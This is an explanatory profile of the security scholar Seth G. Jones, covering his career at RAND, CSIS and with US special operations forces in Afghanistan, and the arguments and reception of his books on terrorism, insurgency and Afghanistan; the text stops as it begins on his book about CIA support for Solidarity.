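# The career and books of Seth G. Jones

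## Who is Seth G. Jones, and what posts has he held?

Seth G. Jones is an American political scientist who heads the Defense and Security Department of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington. He has spent most of his career researching war and security, first at the RAND Corporation and since 2018 at CSIS. Between 2009 and 2011 he worked for the commanders of US special operations forces, first in Kabul and then at the Pentagon.

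Jones's career is worth studying mainly because he both advised on the war in Afghanistan and wrote about it. According to CSIS, he now sits on the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to examine that war. His subjects have shifted with the U.S. government's concerns, from the Taliban and al-Qaeda to Russia, China and American weapons production.

### RAND, CSIS and SOCOM

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. Its name is short for "research and development". RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. Its published list of sponsors includes US government agencies, allied governments, foundations, universities and private companies. It operates four federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that do research for the US government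 and advise its leaders. One of these, the National Defense Research Institute, serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Navy and the military's combatant commands, under a contract that GovCon Wire, a trade news site, valued at $417 million. Legis1, which covers lobbying, reports that $328 million of RAND's $514 million in receipts for fiscal 2024, a little under two-thirds, came from the federal government.

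CSIS was founded in 1962 and is much smaller, with an annual budget of more than $65 million, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Lochlin Partners Recruits CFO for the Center for Strategic and International Studies*. According to CSIS's *Financial Information*, individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies fund its work. Some fund particular projects, and others give without conditions. The fiscal 2025 donor list, introduced in CSIS's *Our Donors*, has separate headings for companies and trade associations and for the governments of the United States and its allies.

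Jones later worked as the liaison between the commander of US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) and the assistant secretary of defense for special operations. SOCOM is the military headquarters that oversees the special operations forces of all the armed services, including the Army's Green Berets and the Navy SEALs. The assistant secretary is a civilian Pentagon official who supervises special operations on behalf of the secretary of defense.

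### Education and first book

Jones graduated from Bowdoin College in Maine in 1995, summa cum laude and with high honors in government. He then earned a master's degree in 1999 and a doctorate in 2004, both in political science, from the University of Chicago. These dates come from the *Curriculum Vitae* he gave the House of Representatives in 2013. Sometime before 2007, he was Europe editor of *The Christian Science Monitor*, a Boston newspaper.

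His first book, *The Rise of European Security Cooperation* (2007), was also about Europe. Jones set out to explain why members of the European Union, which had hardly worked together on security during the Cold War, began to do so after it. Most American scholars doubted that much cooperation was going on, so he spends a large part of the book measuring it. He counts states as cooperating when they adjust their foreign and defense policy to the actual or expected preferences of others, and he looks for this in security institutions, economic sanctions, arms production and military forces.

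The most striking figures are on sanctions. European states that imposed sanctions for foreign policy reasons did so through the European Community 12 percent of the time during the Cold War, and through the EU roughly 78 percent of the time afterward. Research and development on missiles and helicopters also moved almost wholly from the national to the European level, and the EU sent nearly a dozen missions to places such as Macedonia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while the Community had sent none. These counts measure which channel governments chose. They are weaker evidence of how much any government gave up to reach agreement, or of whether the resulting forces were any good. Skeptics such as the writer Robert Kagan mostly complained about the quality of the forces. Jones replied that American military spending is the wrong measure of whether Europeans cooperate with one another.

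He explains the change by the distribution of power among states, which places him in the school of international relations theory called neorealism. In his account two shifts mattered:

- In the world at large, the contest between two superpowers gave way to the dominance of one. European governments no longer had to huddle with Washington against the Soviet Union, and they wanted to be able to send forces abroad and to rely less on the United States.
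- In Europe itself, Germany reunified while American troops were leaving. Leaders in the early 1990s responded with what Jones calls a "binding" strategy, meaning that they tied Germany and its neighbors together in common institutions to keep the peace.

Jones rejects several rival explanations, including pressure from domestic interest groups, a growing shared European identity and spillover from economic integration.

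This put him at odds with John Mearsheimer, the best-known neorealist at Chicago, who expected an American withdrawal to revive rivalry among Europe's great powers. Jones answered that US European Command had already shrunk by 70 percent since 1990 and that cooperation had grown. His point is fair but not decisive, because the United States had cut its forces without leaving and NATO's guarantee still stood. Jones predicted friction between Europe and the United States instead.

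The book very probably grew out of Jones's dissertation, but this is an inference, because his curriculum vitae gives neither the dissertation's title nor his supervisors' names. In the book's acknowledgments he thanks Mearsheimer first among the people who read drafts, along with Charles Glaser, Charles Lipson and others, and calls Chicago's Program on International Security Policy his "intellectual home". He had published an article on the European Union and the security dilemma in the journal *Security Studies* in 2003, a year before he received the doctorate. He finished the book at RAND, where James Dobbins, a former ambassador, gave him the time and resources to do so.

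The fullest review, *Seth G. Jones, The Rise of European Security Cooperation* (Oikonomou, 2011), came from a critic of neorealism. Oikonomou praised the book's evidence and clear writing, and credited Jones with correcting neorealism's failure to explain what Europe was doing. But he objected that Jones looks only at bargains between governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, stands above the member states, and by then it was funding security research and sat on the board of the European Defence Agency. Jones had anticipated this objection and wrote of "cooperation" rather than "integration" because in his view national capitals still made the major decisions, but that choice of words leaves the Commission's role unexplained.

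Oikonomou also found it contradictory that, in Jones's account, Europeans want independence from Washington but are alarmed when American troops go home. The two motives can coexist, since a government that expects to lose its protector has good reason to prepare for the loss. The objection is harder to answer where Europeans kept choosing dependence, as when several countries joined the American-led Joint Strike Fighter program. Oikonomou thought Jones did not explain why the wish to project power abroad took hold in the late 1990s and not in the 1960s or 1980s. He still recommended the book to anyone interested in European security.

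### The posts and their dates

Jones had been at RAND for four years when the book appeared, and much of his work there concerned Afghanistan and rebuilding states after war. The table's dates up to 2011 are those he gave the House, and the later dates come mainly from his employers' announcements.

| Years | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | Senior political scientist | RAND |
| 2009–2010 | Adviser and plans officer to the commanding general of US special operations forces in Afghanistan | Combined Forces Special Operations Component Command–Afghanistan (CFSOCC-A), Kabul |
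| 2010–2011 | Representative of SOCOM's commander to the assistant secretary of defense for special operations | Office of the Secretary of Defense, Pentagon |
| 2011 to about 2018 | Associate director, later director, of the International Security and Defense Policy Center | RAND |
| From 2018 | Harold Brown Chair; director of the Transnational Threats Project | CSIS |
| From January 2021 | Senior vice president; director of the International Security Program | CSIS |
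| From December 2023 | Senior adviser | Beacon Global Strategies |
| From 2024 | President of the Defense and Security Department | CSIS |

Jones had worked at RAND for six years when he left for Kabul, and he returned to RAND afterwards. Later biographies compress this sequence. The current CSIS biography says that he directed the RAND center before joining CSIS and, "before that", served in "several positions" in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and SOCOM. A reader would conclude that he went from the military into research. His own curriculum vitae lists two such positions, the Kabul post and the Pentagon post, which together lasted about two years.

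It is unclear when Jones was promoted to director during his second period at RAND. The record he gave the House, whose latest entries date from 2012, still lists him as associate director. He was no longer director by June 27, 2018, when RAND appointed Christine Wormuth, a former under secretary of defense for policy, to run the center (RAND 2018).

### Teaching

Jones has taught alongside his main jobs since before he finished his doctorate. From 2002 to 2009, he was an adjunct professor in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program, where he taught courses on stability operations and counterinsurgency (the effort to defeat an armed movement fighting a government for control of a country).

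Jones's longest-running post is at the Center for Homeland Defense and Security of the US Naval Postgraduate School, where he has taught since 2005. His students are working officials from the FBI, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and state and local police. The course he described to the House compared how other countries, such as Britain, France and Israel, had dealt with terrorism. He now teaches one called Global Threats with Nadav Morag and Paul Smith. The center's *New Edition of Comparative Homeland Security* describes the course's main assignment, in which each student picks a security practice from abroad, works out whether it would fit American law and institutions, and adapts it into a policy that a US agency could use.

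The dates of Jones's teaching at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) are unclear. His 2013 curriculum vitae lists no post there. KCRW's *Seth Jones*, the radio station's undated guest page from his years as associate director at RAND, lists him as a former adjunct professor at SAIS. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, lists him as a current one after he had become the center's director. Either he taught there twice or one of these pages is wrong. CSIS (2021) listed SAIS as one of his two teaching posts that January, as did FPRI, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, in an undated biography from his time as senior vice president. CSIS now lists only the Naval Postgraduate School, so he seems to have stopped teaching at SAIS sometime after January 2021.

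### Positions at CSIS

Jones joined CSIS in 2018 to take the Harold Brown Chair, a senior research position for work on threats to US national security. At the same time, he took on the Transnational Threats Project, which studied terrorist networks and how rival states act against the United States short of open war. The chair is named after Harold Brown, who was secretary of defense under President Carter and later a CSIS trustee. General James Cartwright was its first holder, from 2011 to 2017, according to CSIS's *Harold Brown Chair*. Jones has kept the chair through every later promotion.

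On January 8, 2021, CSIS made Jones a senior vice president and director of its International Security Program, which does most of its defense research. He succeeded Kathleen Hicks, whom the incoming Biden administration had chosen as deputy secretary of defense. Jones had specialized in terrorism and irregular warfare, and he now also managed work on budgets, missiles, nuclear weapons and space.

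His present title came with a reorganization in 2024, though the exact date is uncertain. In April 2024, CSIS was still assigning a new adviser to the International Security Program, and in July 2024 it described a sister department, for economic security and technology, as newly established. By November 13, CSIS (2024) was quoting Jones as president of the Defense and Security Department, so the change most likely came in the middle of the year, although the list of publications in CSIS's *International Security Program* continues under the old name into December. As president, Jones runs one of four departments. The chief executive heads CSIS as a whole, and that job passed from John Hamre to the retired general Joseph Dunford in 2026, according to iMEdD's *Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)*.

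CSIS says the department has more than 150 people, including non-resident staff, many of whom have main jobs elsewhere. FPRI's earlier biography listed more than 50 resident staff for the old program, so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth. CSIS's *Staff and Experts* lists Emily Harding as vice president and head of the program on intelligence and technology. Other units cover aerospace, missile defense, nuclear issues, the defense budget and critical minerals, and Benjamin Jensen leads the Futures Lab. Daniel Byman directs the Warfare, Irregular Threats, and Terrorism Program, which covers much the same subjects as the project that first brought Jones to CSIS and that he used to direct.

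One unit took a new name during Jones's presidency, when CSIS turned its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group into the Center for the Industrial Base in July 2025 (CSIS, 2025). The center studies government contracting and the companies and suppliers that make American weapons. Its first director, Jerry McGinn, had worked at the Pentagon, RAND and the arms maker Northrop Grumman.

In December 2023, GovCon Wire reported that Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm with a defense practice, had appointed Jones a senior adviser. His CSIS biography does not mention the appointment. The firm's page *Dr. Seth Jones* still lists him as part of its team, but under the CSIS title he gave up in 2024, so it may be out of date. The connection matters more for him than for most scholars because he now writes about what the Pentagon should buy and from whom.

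## What did he do at RAND and with special operations forces?

Jones's early work at RAND was about what outside powers should do in a country after a war. Between 2003 and 2007 he contributed to histories of nation-building by the United States and the United Nations, a study of how a Palestinian state might succeed, and a beginner's guide to nation-building. He lists himself as lead author of three reports from these years: one on law and order after conflict, one on health, and one on American aid to the internal security forces of repressive and transitional governments.

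### How Terrorist Groups End

Police work is also central to *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), which Jones wrote with Martin Libicki, a RAND colleague who specialized in information technology and security. Jones and Libicki took their list of groups from a database of terrorist incidents that RAND ran with the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. They found 648 groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. They counted a group as ended at the earliest sign that it had ceased to exist or given up terrorism.

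By that test, 244 of the 648 groups were still active in 2006. Another 136 had splintered, meaning the group no longer existed but its members kept fighting in other groups. Jones and Libicki excluded both categories and looked for the main cause of the remaining 268 endings. The percentages people usually quote from the study are shares of those 268 groups.

| Outcome by 2006 | All groups | Share of the 268 | Groups in insurgencies | Other groups |
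|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined politics or turned to nonviolence | 114 | 43% | 18 | 96 |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 2 | 105 |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 10 | 17 |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 8 | 12 |
| Splintered | 136 | – | 4 | 132 |
| Still active | 244 | – | 42 | 202 |

Jones and Libicki argue that a group is more likely to settle when its goals are narrow, because the government then has less to lose by compromising. Where no settlement is possible, they favor policing, which for them includes the work of domestic intelligence agencies. Police officers live in the towns where terrorists hide, know the people there and can recruit informers. Armies usually lack that knowledge and risk turning the population against the government by killing civilians.

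A group's size made a large difference. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, which gives an army little to attack. Policing worked well against groups of up to 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Larger groups also lasted longer, but Jones and Libicki point out that they may be larger because they lasted longer and had more time to recruit.

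Large groups are often fighting an insurgency, and the results are different for insurgent groups. Jones and Libicki counted 84 groups that were trying to overthrow a government or secede from it in a conflict that had killed more than 1,000 people. By 2006, 42 of them had ended. Policing ended only two of those, and military force ended eight, or 19 percent. (An earlier passage in the book gives 25 percent for military force, which doesn't match the counts.) Insurgent groups won slightly more often than armies defeated them, and the most common ending was a political settlement.

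The main percentages are uncertain because of limits in the data. Until 1998 the database covered only international attacks, so it probably missed many groups that fought only at home. It also relied on press reports, and Jones and Libicki suspected that it was more likely to include small groups if they were in rich countries. In those countries, 92 of the 96 groups that ended did so through policing or politics, so overrepresenting them would probably make the shares for both too high.

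A more basic weakness is that each group is assigned a single cause for its end. Jones and Libicki accept that groups typically end through a combination of pressures, but they picked out the main one because governments have limited money and attention and need to know what to put first. That aim is sensible, but the categories overlap. They acknowledge that good policing can make terrorism so dangerous that a group gives it up, and such a group may then be counted under politics. The politics category also combines very different groups. It includes the FMLN, the Salvadoran guerrilla movement that signed a peace agreement in 1992 and became a major party. It also includes a group that bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany to protest the imprisonment of an American journalist and later gave up violence.

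Jones and Libicki's own example of military force is hard to code, because it could also reasonably count as policing. In 2006, 25 of the 31 tribes in Iraq's Anbar province formed an alliance against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had been killing their sheikhs. The sheikhs sent young men into the police, and by December the force in Ramadi had doubled to 8,000. American troops protected the sheikhs, and about 35,000 US soldiers were already in the province, but Jones and Libicki give most of the credit to the new policemen, many of them former insurgents who knew who belonged to al-Qaeda.

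Based on these totals, RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a short brief on the study, advised Washington to make police and intelligence work the "backbone" of the campaign against al-Qaeda, with a light American military presence or none. Jones and Libicki also wanted the government to drop the phrase "war on terrorism", which they thought led the public to expect a battlefield victory and let terrorists present themselves as holy warriors when they should be treated as criminals.

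Reviewing *How Terrorist Groups End* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Air Force major Roger Messer praised the study's data but saw a gap in its advice. He asked what a government should do in a failing state that has no reliable police or intelligence service, and gave Afghanistan as an example. Jones was already working on the problem there.

### The case for village defense

Jones had published *Counterinsurgency in Afghanistan* a few months before the terrorism study. The Office of the Secretary of Defense commissioned the book as part of a RAND series on insurgencies. It lists three conditions for success: capable local security forces, above all police; a local government that people accept as legitimate; and an end to outside support for the insurgents. Jones looked at insurgencies since the Second World War and concluded that policymakers repeatedly underestimate how much depends on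 the country's own people. He argued that the United States should put its resources into the Afghan government and its forces.

By 2010 Jones had lost confidence that the government in Kabul could secure Afghanistan alone. In *It Takes the Villages*, a review essay on three books about the country, Jones (2010) complained that foreign officials had been trying to build security from the center since 2001. He wrote that there were too few national troops to protect the countryside, the police were notoriously corrupt, and many rural Afghans did not want a strong government presence. Meanwhile, the Taliban worked village by village, buying off or threatening local leaders, appointing commanders from local clans, and courting tribes that the government had passed over.

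His model was Afghanistan between 1929 and 1978, under the monarchy and the brief republic that followed it. In those years national forces held the cities and main roads, while villages in Pashtun areas policed themselves, often with *arbakai*, unpaid guards who answered to a *jirga*, or council of elders. Jones proposed finding communities that were already resisting the Taliban, training, equipping and monitoring them, and then trying to win over their neighbors.

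Arming villagers risked creating private armies. Jones replied that the guards he had in mind were small, defensive and under the elders' control, unlike the militias of the northern warlords. He called the worry that such forces would break up the state in the long run "an academic debate", because local leaders already held much of the power. He dismissed this worry too quickly, since giving those leaders weapons and foreign backing could still change how they used their power.

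Jones and Muñoz (2010), in *Afghanistan's Local War*, made the fuller case in a 97-page RAND study for the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity, with a chapter on reducing the risks. Arturo Muñoz, his co-author, described the research behind it years later in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Afghanistan’s Local Defense Forces* (2025). RAND researchers put the idea to arbakai commanders in 2009, and the commanders set three conditions:

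- The force had to answer to the jirga and not to the government.
- Its members should not wear uniforms, which would mark them as agents of Kabul.
- They should not draw salaries, which would attract mercenaries and divide the village.

Others objected to the whole plan. Ashraf Ghani, who later became president, told a RAND researcher over dinner that tribal militias had been the bane of Afghan history.

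Muñoz says the researchers had two foreign models in mind. In South Vietnam, the CIA and US special forces armed highland villagers in 1961 and 1962 with quick success, but the program fell apart after the US Army took it over and sent the villagers on offensive missions. In Guatemala, the army organized self-defense patrols in Maya communities in 1982 and 1983. Muñoz calls the patrols effective but notes that the army treated villages that refused to join as guerrilla supporters. A UN-backed truth commission later concluded that the Guatemalan state had committed acts of genocide against Maya groups in those years.

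### Kabul and the Pentagon

In 2009, Jones began working at CFSOCC-A, the special operations headquarters in Kabul. His curriculum vitae describes this work only as "a range of strategic and operational issues", but the *Foreign Affairs* essay gives more detail. He traveled through rural Pashtun areas and worked with leaders of the Noorzai tribe to set up local security and basic services. He found that Noorzai customs in Herat, in the west, differed a good deal from those in Kandahar, in the south. He also met twice in 2009 with Abdul Salam Zaeef, a former Taliban ambassador who wrote one of the books under review.

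In the essay, Jones praised the Local Defense Initiative, a new program that gave village guards training, radios and uniforms but no pay. He wrote that it had been "particularly successful" in the south. The magazine's author note disclosed his post with special operations forces. Readers had good reason to take that post into account, because he had helped start the program.

Jones says he worked at the Pentagon from 2010, contributing to the Afghanistan and Pakistan review that went to President Obama that December and writing assessments for SOCOM, including one on al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The public record does not show what he recommended in the review or whether it changed anything.

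His influence on the village programs is easier to trace, but only partly. Muñoz reports that RAND researchers, whom he does not name, briefed General Edward Reeder, a special operations commander in Afghanistan, in 2009. Reeder liked the proposal and sent it to the US embassy and the Afghan government. Muñoz also quotes Jones, as a former adviser to the special operations commander, recalling what he learned "as we started the program". So Jones helped make the public case for village defense, and he was on the planning staff when special operations forces began to try it.

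There is no good evidence that Jones came up with the program or made any particular decision about it. The Afghan government had already tried a similar scheme in Wardak province, with disappointing results. David Phillips, another RAND researcher, was lobbying his own contacts in the Army. Muñoz credits Lieutenant Colonel Scott Mann with a major role in carrying the program out. People who disliked the original proposal did much to shape its final form.

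### The Afghan Local Police

Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador, feared that local forces would pursue feuds or serve warlords. President Hamid Karzai was reportedly unhappy to have American special forces living in Afghan villages. To satisfy such critics, officials turned the initiative into Village Stability Operations and tied it to a new government force, the Afghan Local Police. In these operations, small American teams lived in villages and trained guards. Diplomatic Courier's *Building A Viable Local Security Force* (2012) dates the concept of the Afghan Local Police to July 2010. According to Muñoz, General David Petraeus said privately that attaching the program to the police was the only way to save it.

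The compromise broke all three of the arbakai commanders' conditions. The guards wore uniforms, drew salaries and answered to the local police chief, although elders still had a say in choosing them. Planners also picked villages because they were near main roads and towns, whereas Jones had wanted to begin with communities already fighting the Taliban. Petraeus then ordered a rapid expansion, and the Americans never had enough teams to supervise the new units or come to their aid.

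Muñoz still thinks the program mostly worked. He cites a RAND anthropologist who found that it seemed to have local support and to reduce enemy attacks, and he takes the Taliban's fierce propaganda against it as a sign that it hurt them. He admits that some local leaders filled the patrols with friends and relatives, that outsiders joined for the money, and that the press reported abuses at checkpoints, though he considers the abuses unrepresentative.

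Outside investigators were more worried about the Afghan Local Police. In 2011 Human Rights Watch reported killings, abductions, illegal raids and land seizures by members of the force in several provinces, and found that the authorities seldom held anyone to account. In 2015 the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction found that the force was poorly supplied and overseen, and that some officials were using its members as bodyguards.

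These findings don't necessarily contradict the claim that attacks fell, since a unit can keep the Taliban out of a valley and also rob the people who live there. But they do count against the plan, because its supporters had promised a force that villagers would regard as theirs. American special forces also lived and fought alongside the guards, so a drop in attacks may owe as much to the Americans as to the villagers. When the American teams left in 2013, Afghan forces mostly failed to replace them, and the program collapsed as the government lost its hold on the countryside.

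Jones has since conceded to Muñoz that the tribal system was under more strain than he had realized, because the Taliban had assassinated so many tribal leaders. This matters a great deal for his argument, which relied on elders who could control armed men.

His advice in Afghanistan was broadly consistent with *How Terrorist Groups End*. Jones and Libicki had made an exception for insurgencies, where they thought force was usually necessary, but they wanted local forces to do most of the fighting and the United States to keep a small presence. Village guards with a few American trainers fit that description. They also resembled the tribal police of Anbar, although the sheikhs there had turned on al-Qaeda before the Americans began to expand the arrangement.

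Jones's 2010 essay fits the study's findings less well on politics. Of the 42 insurgent groups that had ended, 18 did so through a political settlement. Jones and Libicki thought there might be room to negotiate with such groups, since most of them wanted to change one government or one border. In the essay, however, Jones concentrated on persuading junior and mid-level fighters to defect. Given the study's figures, he had reason to pay more attention to a settlement with the Taliban's leaders. He also had reason to fear a Taliban victory like the one in 2021, since ten of the 42 groups had won.

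### Two congressional panels

Jones has taken part in two panels on counterterrorism or war that Congress set up. According to *Seth G. Jones*, his official biography at the Afghanistan War Commission, he served in 2014 on a panel that reviewed how the FBI had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. He was most likely on the staff or an adviser, though the biography's wording suggests he was a commissioner. The panel's only commissioners were Edwin Meese, Timothy Roemer and Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar with whom Jones had written an article in 2008.

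He is a full member of the Afghanistan War Commission, one of 16. Congress asked the commission to study the whole war, from June 2001 to August 2021, including combat, diplomacy, intelligence and the training of Afghan forces. By the end of July 2026, it had interviewed 307 people (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). The White House had also given it records of the Obama administration's deliberations over sending more troops. Chaudhary and Jackson (2026) announced in *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* that congressional leaders had since approved another year of work and that the final report is now due in August 2027.

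Jones is thus helping the commission judge programs he promoted and a war in which he advised American commanders. The law that created the commission bars former cabinet secretaries, four-star officers and under secretaries who were directly involved in the war, but not their advisers. Excluding everyone with a past role would have deprived the commission of much of its expertise, and its members also include Anand Gopal, a journalist whose reporting was highly critical of the American campaign. The 2026 interim report describes no procedure for members to stand aside when the commission assesses work they took part in.

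## What do his books on insurgency, terrorism and covert action argue?

### In the Graveyard of Empires (2009)

Jones published *In the Graveyard of Empires* in 2009, the year he left RAND for Kabul. He set out to explain why the United States, which had driven the Taliban from power within months in 2001, faced a serious insurgency by 2006. He used thousands of declassified government documents and interviewed people who had made or carried out U.S. policy, including Zalmay Khalilzad, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, and Karl Eikenberry, who had commanded troops there before he became ambassador.

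Jones thought the early gains were real. As HistoryNet's review recounts, the Taliban were still at bay in 2004, schools and hospitals had reopened, and Afghans had elected a government. But that government hardly reached beyond the cities. By 2006 three crises had come together in what Jones called a "perfect storm", a passage that Kakutani, in *The Choices That Closed a Window Into Afghanistan*, quotes in her New York Times review:

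- **Iraq:** The invasion of 2003 drew away troops, money and expertise, and the force that remained in Afghanistan was too small to deal with the rising violence.
- **Kabul:** Corruption spread through the government and caused discontent across the country.
- **Pakistan:** The Taliban and al-Qaeda used bases across the border to launch more attacks. Jones reported that Pakistan's military intelligence service and its Frontier Corps, a paramilitary force, helped the Taliban and sometimes fought alongside them.

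These problems made one another worse. When the United States appeared to be reducing its forces in 2005, for example, Pakistani officials had more reason to keep backing the Taliban.

Jones wanted Washington to fight corruption, build up the Afghan army and police, and act against the sanctuary in Pakistan. He wrote that security in the countryside had to come from local institutions, especially tribal ones, because foreign armies had never established law and order in Afghanistan. This was the idea behind the village defense plan he promoted a year later.

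The Council on Foreign Relations gave the book the silver medal and $7,500 in its 2010 Arthur Ross Book Award, behind Liaquat Ahamed's history of central bankers, *Lords of Finance*. The Air Force chief of staff put Jones's book on his 2010 reading list. Wadsworth (2010), a Marine colonel who reviewed it for the Naval War College, admired the research but found that more than a thousand notes and many one-line character sketches got in the way of the story.

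Michael Rouland, an Air Force historian, made a more serious criticism in a review for Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He thought the title's metaphor misled readers, because Persians, Greeks, Arabs, Mongols and Mughals had conquered Afghanistan, and Afghans had absorbed religion, language, art and technology from them. He argued that calling the country a graveyard continued a long habit of dismissing Afghans as unruly and warlike. He also complained that Jones recounted the war against the Soviet Union through Russian and Pakistani efforts and denied Afghans agency in their own history.

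Rouland is right about the title, and Jones's argument supports him. If the insurgency grew because of decisions that Washington, Kabul and Islamabad made after 2001, the fate of Alexander the Great explains very little. Another reviewer, Dacia McPherson, took the book to mean that foreign intervention is possible and not certain to end in defeat. The complaint about agency applies less to the later chapters, where Jones counts corrupt Afghan officials and frustrated villagers among the main causes of the war.

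### The diagnosis after the Taliban's return

Evidence published since 2021 supports Jones most clearly on corruption. The *Final Report* (2025) of the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) describes how insiders stole an estimated $982 million from Kabul Bank, which handled the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police. Gene Aloise, the acting inspector general, told reporters that the Afghan government was "essentially a white-collar criminal enterprise", according to CBS News.

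But SIGAR puts more of the blame on the United States than Jones's summary does. American forces allied with abusive strongmen from the start, and some of these men used the forces to settle private scores. Nick Carter, a British general, recalled that the coalition had believed the governor of Kandahar when he named his enemies as Taliban, and that this drove people to join the insurgency.

The same evidence complicates Jones's advice. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, was as local as any village elder. He kept order, and US special forces mentored his men, but he was widely accused of torture and extrajudicial killing. Jones had wanted elders in charge, not men like Raziq, but Washington found it hard to support local rule without supporting whoever already held power.

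The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) supports his argument about Pakistan. It says Pakistan's unwillingness to deny the Taliban sanctuary "enabled the insurgency in meaningful ways". This support is weaker than it looks because Jones is one of the commissioners and the commission calls its observations provisional.

The argument about Iraq is the hardest to settle. Interviews by the commission suggest that Iraq affected the war before 2003. The military was planning for both countries in parallel on September 11, 2001, and concern about Iraq influenced the size of the first force sent to Afghanistan. Commanders also kept that force small because they didn't want to look like Soviet occupiers.

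President Obama later sent tens of thousands of extra troops, and Congress appropriated more than $80 billion for the Afghan security forces. Yet late in the war the Taliban held more territory than at any earlier point. Jones could reply that the best opportunity had passed by 2006. But several former officials told SIGAR that success may never have been achievable, whatever the strategy or resources. Records from the government's 2006 and 2009 strategic reviews might help to decide between these views, but in August 2026 the Afghanistan War Commission was still waiting for some of them.

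The three crises also leave out whether Washington missed a chance for a political settlement by treating the Taliban and al-Qaeda as a single enemy in the early years, a question the commission is examining. Serious talks came only after American forces and leverage had shrunk.

### Hunting in the Shadows (2012)

Jones's next book, *Hunting in the Shadows*, was a history of al-Qaeda and the campaign against it. To explain why the group's violence had risen and fallen since 1998, he drew on court records from terrorism trials, government documents and interviews with officials, according to Publishers Weekly. He argued that the violence had come in three waves, each followed by a setback for al-Qaeda.

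The first wave began with the bombings of two American embassies in Africa in 1998, peaked on September 11, 2001, and ended after the Taliban lost power and al-Qaeda lost its base. The second followed the invasion of Iraq, which brought recruits to al-Qaeda and angered some young Muslims in Europe so much that they carried out attacks at home. The third came from Yemen, where the American-born cleric Anwar al-Awlaki helped plan the failed bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009.

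In NPR's *Predicting Al-Qaida's Future By Examining Its Past* (2012), Jones attributed the waves to large Western armies in Muslim countries, which helped al-Qaeda recruit, and to weak states, which gave it somewhere to train. He said al-Qaeda then damaged itself by killing Muslim civilians. Its leaders had written to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who ran the Iraqi branch, pleading with him to stop. As in his earlier account of Anbar, Jones credited that branch's defeat to local Sunnis rather than to the extra troops President Bush sent in 2007. He therefore recommended a "light footprint" of intelligence work, special operations and policing, and help for fragile governments.

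Heller (2012), in the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, liked this advice but thought Jones took the danger from al-Qaeda as seriously as the terrorists and his official sources did. She wrote that many of the plotters he described were bunglers, and that even the Madrid and London bombers were amateurs who had learned by trial and error. Her point about the sources is good, because officials and prosecutors spend their time on threats. But unskilled attackers can still be dangerous, since the bombers in those two cities killed more than 240 people.

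Jones's waves are more useful for describing the attacks than for explaining them. He listed Bali among the attacks of the second wave, for instance, but the deadlier of the two major bombings there was in October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq. With only three cases, it's also hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

Later events fit Jones's warning about losing interest in weak states better than his warning about invasions. The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, seized Mosul in 2014, less than three years after American troops had left Iraq, and no new invasion had set it off. This suggests that a light footprint can also be inadequate. Jones told NPR that an American strike on Iran could also start another wave, a prediction that the 2026 war with Iran now tests.

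### Waging Insurgent Warfare (2016)

In *Waging Insurgent Warfare*, Jones turned from particular enemies to insurgency in general. He used case studies and a data set of 181 insurgencies between 1946 and 2015, which, according to Small Wars Journal, records more than a hundred factors for each. He wrote mainly about how rebels fight, a subject that most books on counterinsurgency had treated only from the government's side.

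Kerry (2018), a former Marine who had advised Iraqi police, summarizes Jones's account of how insurgencies begin. People need a grievance, which Jones linked to low incomes and to religious or ethnic polarization. They also need a government too weak to stop them, and money, weapons or other resources.

Once the war starts, rebels choose among three strategies. Guerrilla warfare, the most common, means raids and ambushes that avoid the government's main forces. Conventional warfare means open battle. A "punishment" strategy uses violence against civilians to discourage resistance. Jones also studied how groups organize themselves, spread propaganda and win foreign support.

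According to RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016), Jones found that about three-quarters of insurgencies ended with a military victory for one side or the other. Insurgents were most likely to lose when they committed large-scale brutality against civilians and had no support from a great power.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with *How Terrorist Groups End*, in which political settlements ended as many insurgent groups as victory and military defeat combined. The counts differ partly because the older one covers individual groups in a terrorism database, while the newer one covers whole wars and starts two decades further back. Which count is used matters for policy because the newer one makes negotiation look much less promising.

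Vladimir Rauta, a specialist in proxy wars who reviewed the book for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, praised its mix of statistics and cases but objected that punishment isn't really a separate strategy, because guerrillas and conventional armies can both use it. He also wanted a clearer line between foreign states that send troops and those that only send help, since the two produce different results. Both objections affect the book's statistics, since researchers might, for example, classify the same brutal guerrilla campaign differently.

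Jones applied his findings to the Islamic State and predicted that its attacks on civilians would "lead to their demise". The group lost its last territory in Syria in 2019. He was right about the result, but the cause is less clear because a large air campaign and several ground forces were also fighting the group. The Taliban's victory in 2021 doesn't fit well with his finding about outside support, though he described a tendency, which one exception doesn't refute. The Taliban had a sanctuary in Pakistan, but no great power sponsored them on anything like the scale of American aid to Kabul.

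### A Covert Action (2018)

In *A Covert Action*, Jones examined how the CIA helped Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, after General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. He drew on declassified documents and interviews with the CIA officers involved, according to The Washington Times' *A Covert Action* (2018).

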